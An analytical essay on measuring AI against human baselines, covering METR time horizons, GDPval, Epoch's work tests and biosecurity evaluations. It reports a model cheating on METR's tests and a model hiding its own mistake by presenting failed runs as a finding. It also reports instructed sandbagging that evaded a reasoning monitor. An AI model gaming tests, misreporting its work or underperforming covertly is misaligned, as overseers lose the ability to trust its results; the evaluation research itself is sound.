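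Tests of whether a model can replace human annotators use other rules. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out one annotator at a time. They compare how often the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does with how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does. They suggest letting the model fall short on this measure by 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more to hire. In their experiments, almost every model failed with a margin below 0.05 and almost every model passed with one above 0.3, so the choice of margin could decide the verdict. Their rule of thumb seems too generous for some expert work, since people often hire experts because mistakes would be serious. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes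 among the things a researcher should consider.

Omar and colleagues tie the margin to human disagreement instead. Their standard setting lets disagreement in a panel rise by at most 10% when a model replaces one of its members. If people's agreement is 0.8, where 1 is perfect, it may fall to 0.78, and if it is 0.4, it may fall to 0.34. Models met this standard in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, or in 95 with the best choice of instructions for each pair. Allowing a wider margin when people disagree more makes sense if the items are ambiguous, but if people disagree because they are careless, their carelessness makes the test easier for the model to pass.

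Even with a well-chosen margin, small losses can add up over time. If one recogniser is at most a point worse than people, and its replacement is at most a point worse than that, the replacement could be two points worse than people even though both passed their tests. Medical researchers call this "biocreep". AI developers replace their models often, so they should compare each new version with the original human baseline as well as with the previous version.

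## Comparisons with people in professional work and general ability

Evaluators can't score a legal brief or a research plan by counting wrong words against a reference transcript, so they use other methods to compare AI with people at professional work. Some measure how long a task takes people to find out how hard it is, some ask professionals to choose between a colleague's work and a machine's, and some grade the machine's work as an employer would. The same model can do very well by one method and very poorly by another.

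### Human time as a unit

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by the nonprofit evaluator METR, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

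A technical note from METR (2026) explains the calculation. The test has about 230 tasks, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

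$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Rearranging gives the task length for any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In March 2026, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Assuming an illustrative slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be about 70 minutes and its 99% horizon about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the 20-second figure is unreliable. Still, a 50% horizon of 12 hours is little assurance to someone who needs the job done right nearly every time.

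A model that succeeds half the time on tasks near its horizon can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A user would learn more from knowing which third a task belonged to than from knowing the horizon.

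The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to one half at a longer task length. The choice of tasks matters even more. Leaving out the 15% or so of tasks that are public reduced the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

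### Where the human times come from

For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do the work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so two hours and eight hours average to four. The professionals are new to the project, and someone who already knew it would be faster, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

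According to METR (2026), as of January 2026 people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the others were estimates. METR calculates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Some of the tasks listed as longest are probably there only because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR says the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

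Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that a task is hard, but METR's average ignores that person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the leading models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test for one bias that might change it by more. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would look slower.

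Because a time horizon leaves out people's failures, it also doesn't show whether a model performs as well as people do. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts at 12-hour tasks has a 12-hour horizon whether half of the professionals who try those tasks succeed or nearly all of them do. It matches the professionals in the first case and is far behind them in the second. To make that comparison, METR would have to report how often people succeed at tasks of each length, as well as how long they take.

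Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

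### The newest horizons

By the spring of 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the leading models well. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on the tests.

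*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer to complete. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The "week" depends on estimates of how long the tasks take people. If the error on a 40-hour estimate is like the errors METR found earlier, the true length could easily be anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Averaging over many tasks reduces that uncertainty, but only if the estimators don't all err in the same direction.

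Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can check most of the original tasks, and developers can train models on work of that kind by rewarding correct results. METR had already found that agents perform substantially worse when a person judges the whole piece of work than when a program checks whether it passes. Completing a working week of checkable software tasks therefore demonstrates much less than doing a software engineer's job for a week.

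The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has adopted METR's method, mostly without timing people on the tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* bases the lengths of both software and cyber tasks on experts' estimates of how long an expert would take. By mid-2025 the best models completed over 40% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023, and the time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling about every eight months.

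Expert estimates of how long tasks take are easier to collect than timings, and they may be good enough for measuring a trend. If experts always guess twice the true time, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. It changes only if they misjudge long tasks by a different factor from short ones. However, a claim about the level of ability, such as "can do a day's work", would be off by the same factor of two. AISI's figures are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how they compare with people today.

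### Blind comparison by professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) compares finished work by AI models and professionals in 44 occupations, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished example for each, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human's work with a model's without knowing which was which.

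In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The usual headline figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model equal to the professionals would score above 50%. If two equally good workers tied on 10% of tasks and split the rest evenly, each would win or tie 55%.

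Two professional judges who compared the same pair of work samples gave the same verdict about 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and suppose that each judge independently picks the better sample with the same probability, that probability must be about 82%, because 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.71. A model whose work was better on only 20% of tasks would then appear to win 31%, and one whose work was better on 80% would appear to win 69%. Judging errors therefore move results towards 50%, which helps whichever side is behind. This made little difference when GDPval's best model scored close to 50%, but a score of 83% may understate the true lead.

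As in the translation tests, each comparison sets the AI's work against one person's, so the win rate doesn't measure how often one professional would beat another.

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar criterion to different work, and AI systems have scored much lower on it. Its tasks are real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in late 2025, within weeks of the 47.6% result on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the gain came from better supporting software.

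Both tests measure whether the machine's work is as good as a professional's, so most of the gap must come from which tasks were chosen and how evaluators judged them. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks. A model that writes a good memo may still be unable to deliver a usable three-dimensional design. "AI matches professionals at half of their work" and "AI can do one freelance job in forty" were both fair reports of late-2025 results, but each was incomplete without a list of the tasks tested.

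Even a perfect score on either test would not show that AI could do a whole job, because professionals spend much of their day working out what the task is. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

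Which work to include is also disputed. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so unevenly spread. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This seems a sensible way to track the most expensive models in the fields where customers will pay for them. But it is the wrong sample for a claim about professional work in general, because it excludes many professionals on the grounds that AI matters less to them.

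### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that their colleagues do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the output by the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

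In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work from a person. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. This one mistake made the result misleading, regardless of how many other criteria the work met.

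A month later, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. But two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

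A model can average 82% and still pass no tasks. If a task has 20 criteria and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows why a model's average improves long before people can stop checking its work.

These results are the closest here to an actual decision about replacing people, because the evaluators are also the employers. But they come from one small organisation whose staff know exactly what they like. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That is reasonable for a test meant to track what is still difficult, but it means that "no task" covers only the work left after AI had taken over part of it.

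The employee standard is also based on what the job requires, not on measured human performance. To conclude from this evidence that the models are worse than people, one would need to know how often an employee's first draft meets every criterion, and some drafts surely go back for changes. Epoch's staff can presumably fix their drafts when a colleague points out a problem, so a fairer comparison might give both the models and the staff a round of comments before final grading.

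The same models do well on benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and described this as parity with people in practice. Astra then failed every task in Epoch's October test. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 and Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's own index of benchmark results, on which Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

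The benchmarks show that Astra can solve extremely hard problems when someone has stated the problem and the answer can be checked. Epoch's tasks also require a worker to decide what matters and notice when a result makes no sense, and strong performance in mathematics is poor evidence that a system can do this.

### A direct contest

Persuasion allows a more direct comparison, because evaluators can observe whether listeners change their minds or give money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

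This design doesn't need reference answers or judges of quality. Employers also pay canvassers to raise donations, so the second comparison is more informative than the first about replacing people. Debate champions are skilled, but they are used to persuading judges under formal rules, which is somewhat different from changing a stranger's opinion in conversation.

A contest still has to specify its conditions. Canvassers usually work face to face or by telephone, where they can use their voice and manner. A typed exchange would take both away, but would suit a language model well. "Three times as effective" could also describe a rise in the share of people who donate from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. And the result would cover only persuasion. A fundraiser also has to keep donors' trust, so an AI that did well in the contest by making false claims would do the job badly.

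### What "human-level" could mean for general ability

A claim about general ability has to combine many comparisons of this kind. Under the ten-faculty framework of Burnell and colleagues, a certifier could require a system to score above the median on every faculty, or at the 99th percentile on every one. Few people would meet even the first standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 10²⁰ would meet the second, so it is closer to the ability of a committee of specialists than to that of any individual.

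Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped write that framework, also uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

A system could qualify as Minimal AGI without matching the median profile, or the reverse, although the two standards sound similar. By definition, half of all people are below the median on any faculty, and most of them can still hold a conversation, learn a new job and plan a journey. A system at the 30th percentile in social cognition would therefore fail the median standard but might well meet Legg's standard for Minimal AGI. Another system could score above the median on every faculty and still be unable to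 do some ordinary task that the tests left out. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). Forecasters who give odds on Minimal AGI therefore need an agreed list of ordinary tasks, or they could disagree about whether the same system counts.

Current models are stronger in some abilities than in others. When Romero and colleagues put several abilities on a common human scale, AI scored higher on knowledge than on the others. Technical abilities also vary. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on the software benchmarks alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A software firm that chose by the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower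 on software.

An average can hide a much lower score on one faculty. For example, a hypothetical system at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 15th on metacognition would have an average percentile of 87, despite being poor at recognizing what it doesn't know.

| Standard | Verdict on this system |
|---|---|
| Average percentile above 50 | Passes easily |
| Above the median on all ten faculties | Fails on metacognition |
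| 99th percentile on all ten | Fails on all ten |
| Minimal AGI | Depends on whether someone at the 15th percentile for metacognition can still do what people typically do |

The system clearly passes only the first standard, which is the worst guide to whether anyone could rely on the system without supervision. Its strength in nine faculties makes its weakness in the tenth more dangerous, because a user who has seen 50 excellent answers has little reason to doubt the next.

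Current models have a similar weakness. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, lets models decline to answer and measures how often they guess on the questions they fail to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

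Accuracy alone can't show these differences. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with the highest of these guessing rates and the other with the lowest. The first gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, while the second gives one or two wrong answers and declines 38. About 28% of the answers a user receives from the first model are wrong, compared with under 3% from the second.

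The guessing rate is harder to assign to a column of a profile. A model may guess because it can't detect when it lacks an answer, which would be a failure of metacognition, or because its training rewarded any answer over none. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's willingness to take risks as a propensity, separate from its abilities. Evaluators could distinguish these two causes of guessing by changing the penalty for a wrong answer. If a model guesses much less when the penalty is higher, its metacognition is better than its usual behaviour suggests.

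Artificial Analysis's rates also compare models only with one another. People bluff too, especially in examinations, so a rate of 59% isn't necessarily worse than a typical person's, and 4% isn't necessarily better. Finding out would require a human baseline from people given the same questions, the same penalty for mistakes and the same option of saying "I don't know".

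## Expert baselines in tests for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a new model, leading developers test whether it could give serious help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. These dangerous-capability evaluations help them decide which safeguards the model needs. Evaluators cannot ethically test the harm itself, so they set questions and tasks that require similar skills and compare the model's scores with those of trained people.

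In tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer gains from a high human score if outscoring experts means that its model needs costly safeguards. This is the reverse of the incentive for a company that wants to call its speech recogniser as good as people, which gains from a low human score. Hurried or poorly motivated experts make models look more dangerous than they are, and an unusually demanding expert standard makes them look safer.

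### Novices and experts as thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework that ties safeguards to levels of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. In biology and chemistry, both companies distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones. The wording below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which report how each company tested its model.

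| Level | Human comparison | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novice | "meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors to create known severe threats" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Expert | "uplift an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or do all the engineering without people |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Novice | "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon" |
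| Anthropic, CB-2 | Rare expert | "functionally replacing rare expert talent" |

OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical, and Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2.

The novice thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. CB-2 is closer to a parity claim, since a model can replace a rare expert only if it does the work about as well. Parity is hard to test here because few such experts exist to set the standard. Anthropic decided that an earlier model, Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believes Mythos 5.1 also falls short, "with some uncertainty".

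None of these thresholds is a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, quotes the framework's definition of a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". It notes that the framework doesn't specify how many novices the model would have to enable, so the threshold could mean one in 10,000 or all of them. The wording also changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, and Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Two models can therefore fall on the same side of "the CB-2 threshold" under different standards.

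To turn these definitions into a test, OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing and rarely write down. It runs four tests of that skill and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, based on expert performance.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which test-takers read about a laboratory experiment and say what went wrong or what to do next. The nonprofit SecureBio describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

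Thirty-six virologists answered questions from SecureBio's test, chosen to match the fields they had named as their own, and averaged 22.1%. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The first model to beat the median virologist, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had come out in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the test.

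Later models have widened the gap. In April 2026 SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, above every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio measured Astra at 57.8%.

Even if a model outscores all 36 virologists in a random sample, as many as 8% of the profession could still be better than it (0.92³⁶ is about 5%). The experts also answered only part of the test, which makes their individual scores unreliable. On another SecureBio test, which covers very rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

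### How OpenAI sets its thresholds

For three of its four tests, OpenAI compares models with the 80th percentile of expert scores, which only a fifth of the experts exceed, rather than with the average expert. For the fourth, it uses the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Test | Human standard | Threshold (%) | Astra (%) | Astra if refusals count as correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
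| VCT | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Most common expert answer | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |

ProtocolQA presents published laboratory procedures with serious mistakes inserted, describes the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI turned 108 of its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. The 54% often cited as the expert baseline is the 80th percentile of expert scores, so a model that scores below it is not necessarily worse than a typical expert. OpenAI doesn't report the average. On the VCT, the 80th percentile is about nine points above the average. If the gap on ProtocolQA were as large as 13 points, Astra's score of 41.4%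 would match the average scientist's.

These thresholds depend heavily on a few people's scores because the samples are small. Among 19 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the fourth-best score, so one scientist's bad day could have moved the threshold by several points. Among 12 people, it lies between the second- and third-best scores.

Astra also did no better on ProtocolQA than GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier OpenAI model that scored 43.8%, although VCT scores kept rising over the same period. Current models may really be weak at this kind of repair, or the answer key for this open-ended test may reject good alternatives, as the audits of physics benchmarks found. Only a check of the answers marked wrong would show which explanation is right.

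### When the model refuses or holds back

The last two columns of the table differ because Astra refuses some questions that look dangerous. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly, and someone might later find a way around the refusal. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal as correct, which it treats as an upper limit.

This choice decides whether Astra passes the Tacit Knowledge test. The test has 60 questions, and the two scores imply that Astra answered 38 correctly, answered 6 wrongly and refused 16. The 80% threshold is 48 correct answers, so Astra would pass if it knew the answers to at least 10 of the 16 questions it refused. It was right on 86% of the questions it answered, so it probably knew that many, although the refused questions may be harder.

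SecureBio instead excludes refused questions. By that method, OpenAI's VCT results for Astra would come to about 60%, so the same answers can yield 56%, 60% or 63%. All three are far above the experts' 22.1%, but on a test where the model's and experts' scores were close, a reader would need to know which method each report used.

A model could also give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging and which is harder to spot than a refusal. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. These models were following instructions,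 and UK AISI reported in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of a model sandbagging spontaneously. Still, a low score, unlike a high one, shows what a model knows only if the model was trying to answer correctly.

### The UK institute's question sets

UK AISI has private tests with more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. Its experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or up to about 61% in biology. On questions about failed experiments, the experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms.

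Most of these experts had PhDs in relevant subjects, but the institute also accepted equivalent professional experience, such as four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know a lot about which experiments are dangerous without ever having troubleshot a failed one. The institute doesn't report how many of the experts came from policy, but if many did, the baseline would be too low for questions about laboratory technique.

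It also tested advice about photographs, such as a picture of colonies in a dish, because beginners may not know how to describe what they see. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of these questions. Models were far behind until shortly before they overtook the experts in mid-2025.

### What ABC-Bench asked of its experts

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on practical computer work rather than on answering questions. It has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, getting a design past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a laboratory robot. For the expert baseline, the researchers recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of programming in Python. The biologists had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each task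 they completed. They were not allowed to use AI, and the researchers checked screenshots to make sure they didn't.

| Average score (0 to 1) | Experts | Number of experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA fragments | 0.33 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Supplier checks | 0.22 | 13 | 0.78 |
| Laboratory robot | 0.20 | 9 | 1.00 |

All eight models outperformed the median expert on every task for which they had a score. On the DNA fragments task, this may mean very little. The published average, its standard error and the models' percentile ranks all fit a simple pattern in which one expert got everything right, four scored 0.75 and seven scored zero. If so, the median expert scored zero, and a model could beat the median by getting anything right. No expert would have scored close to the average of 0.33, and a model that scored 0.75 would match four of the five experts who scored above zero.

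Liu and colleagues acknowledge several reasons why the experts may have done badly. The tasks required code, but a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand. Several submissions contained programming mistakes, even after the researchers had corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation. The experts also had no feedback between tasks, which might have taught them to spend less time reading and more time checking. Liu and colleagues recommend letting experts use their usual tools, even when these differ from the agents'. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that people were most competitive on the supplier checks, which had no published method, and suggests that this task may be the most informative for biosecurity.

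The test conditions may have held the models back too. When Liu and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini-high control a real robot, a human assistant passed error messages back to the model until its code ran. All three attempts then produced the intended DNA, a better success rate than in the simulated version, where the model often failed to check its own work.

### What a low expert score can mean

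The virologists' low score of 22% may be due to the questions, the working conditions or the answer key, as well as to gaps in their knowledge of their own field.

The VCT's questions are hard by design, and its scoring makes them harder. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true statement and no false one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, would get all five statements of a typical question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). A model that scores 56% would have to judge about 89% of statements correctly. On these assumptions, a gap of 22% to 56% on whole questions is equivalent to a gap of 74% to 89% on individual statements. The model is ahead either way, but the per-statement figures give a better idea of what it would be like to ask the person or the model for advice.

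Time and pay matter more on a long task. The ABC-Bench experts spent 175 hours in total, or almost five hours per attempt, so many of them probably reached the time limit. They received $200, roughly $40 an hour, for making a reasonable effort, whether or not their answer was right, so someone unsure of a solution had no financial reason to keep checking it. A person planning serious harm would have weeks to work and a strong motive.

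The VCT's answer key may be open to dispute. Each answer is what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio was surprised by how rarely individual experts arrived at it. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have absorbed what many specialists have written, and so are good at predicting what experts would agree on. That is useful to someone who needs advice, but an expert who rejected the consensus for a good reason would lose the mark. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. To find out which answer is right, one could show both to new virologists without saying where they came from, or run the experiment.

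How much these doubts matter depends on how the human score is used. If a low score leads a developer to add safeguards too early, the result is some inconvenience to legitimate biologists. If the same score supports a headline that AI outperforms virologists, it could lead a laboratory to trust AI advice it should have checked.

### Trials with people

A model can score well without being much use to a beginner, who has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and then carry out the work by hand. Researchers test this directly in uplift trials, where they give some participants a model and others only the internet, then compare the two groups' results.

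| Trial | Task | Gain with a model | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) | Biology problems at a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| UK AISI | Writing a workable laboratory procedure | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) | Laboratory work | 1.42 times the success | 0.74 to 2.62 |

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of problems. Four of the sets had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. But the models did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices must sometimes have failed to ask for a good answer or to accept it. A model's score when working alone can therefore overstate what a novice gets from it today, but it may also indicate how much novices could gain as they learn to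 use models well.

UK AISI's slightly larger figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of people with the internet alone could write a workable procedure, multiplying their odds by 4.7 would raise the share to 54%, or 2.7 times as many people.

The laboratory trial is the closest of the three to the risk that safety frameworks are meant to address. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with or without models. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and some readers have taken this as evidence that models don't help novices in a laboratory.

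That is a mistake because the interval runs from 0.74, which would mean models reduce success by about a quarter, to 2.62, which would mean they more than double it. If 20% of novices succeeded at a task without a model, the share with one could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. To show that uplift is negligible, the whole interval would have to lie below a margin chosen in advance, as in a non-inferiority test.

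The trial was also too small to reliably detect a gain of the size it found. Suppose again that 20% of novices succeed without a model, and that a model raises this 1.42-fold, to about 28%. With about 76 people in each group, a comparison on a single task would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 400 people per group. In a smaller laboratory study by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), the ten participants also seemed to do somewhat better with models, but a study of that size could have detected only a very large effect.

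When the larger trial took place, models had only just overtaken experts at interpreting laboratory photographs. Its novices used models from mid-2025, and the leading score on the VCT has since risen from 43.8% to 57.8%. A novice in late 2026 can get better advice and probably knows more about how to ask for it. The 2025 result is therefore not evidence that Astra is safe, though better advice doesn't prove that uplift is now large, since clumsy hands and unfamiliar equipment limit beginners however good the advice is. UK AISI says that novices in its own unpublished studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That pattern is weak evidence by itself, because the most determined participants may have done more of everything, including asking questions.

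OpenAI's 2025 framework measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, but the control group in a 2025 trial, which works without a model, can search the internet of 2025. If the internet has become more helpful to beginners since 2021, the trial will understate the gain as the framework defines it.

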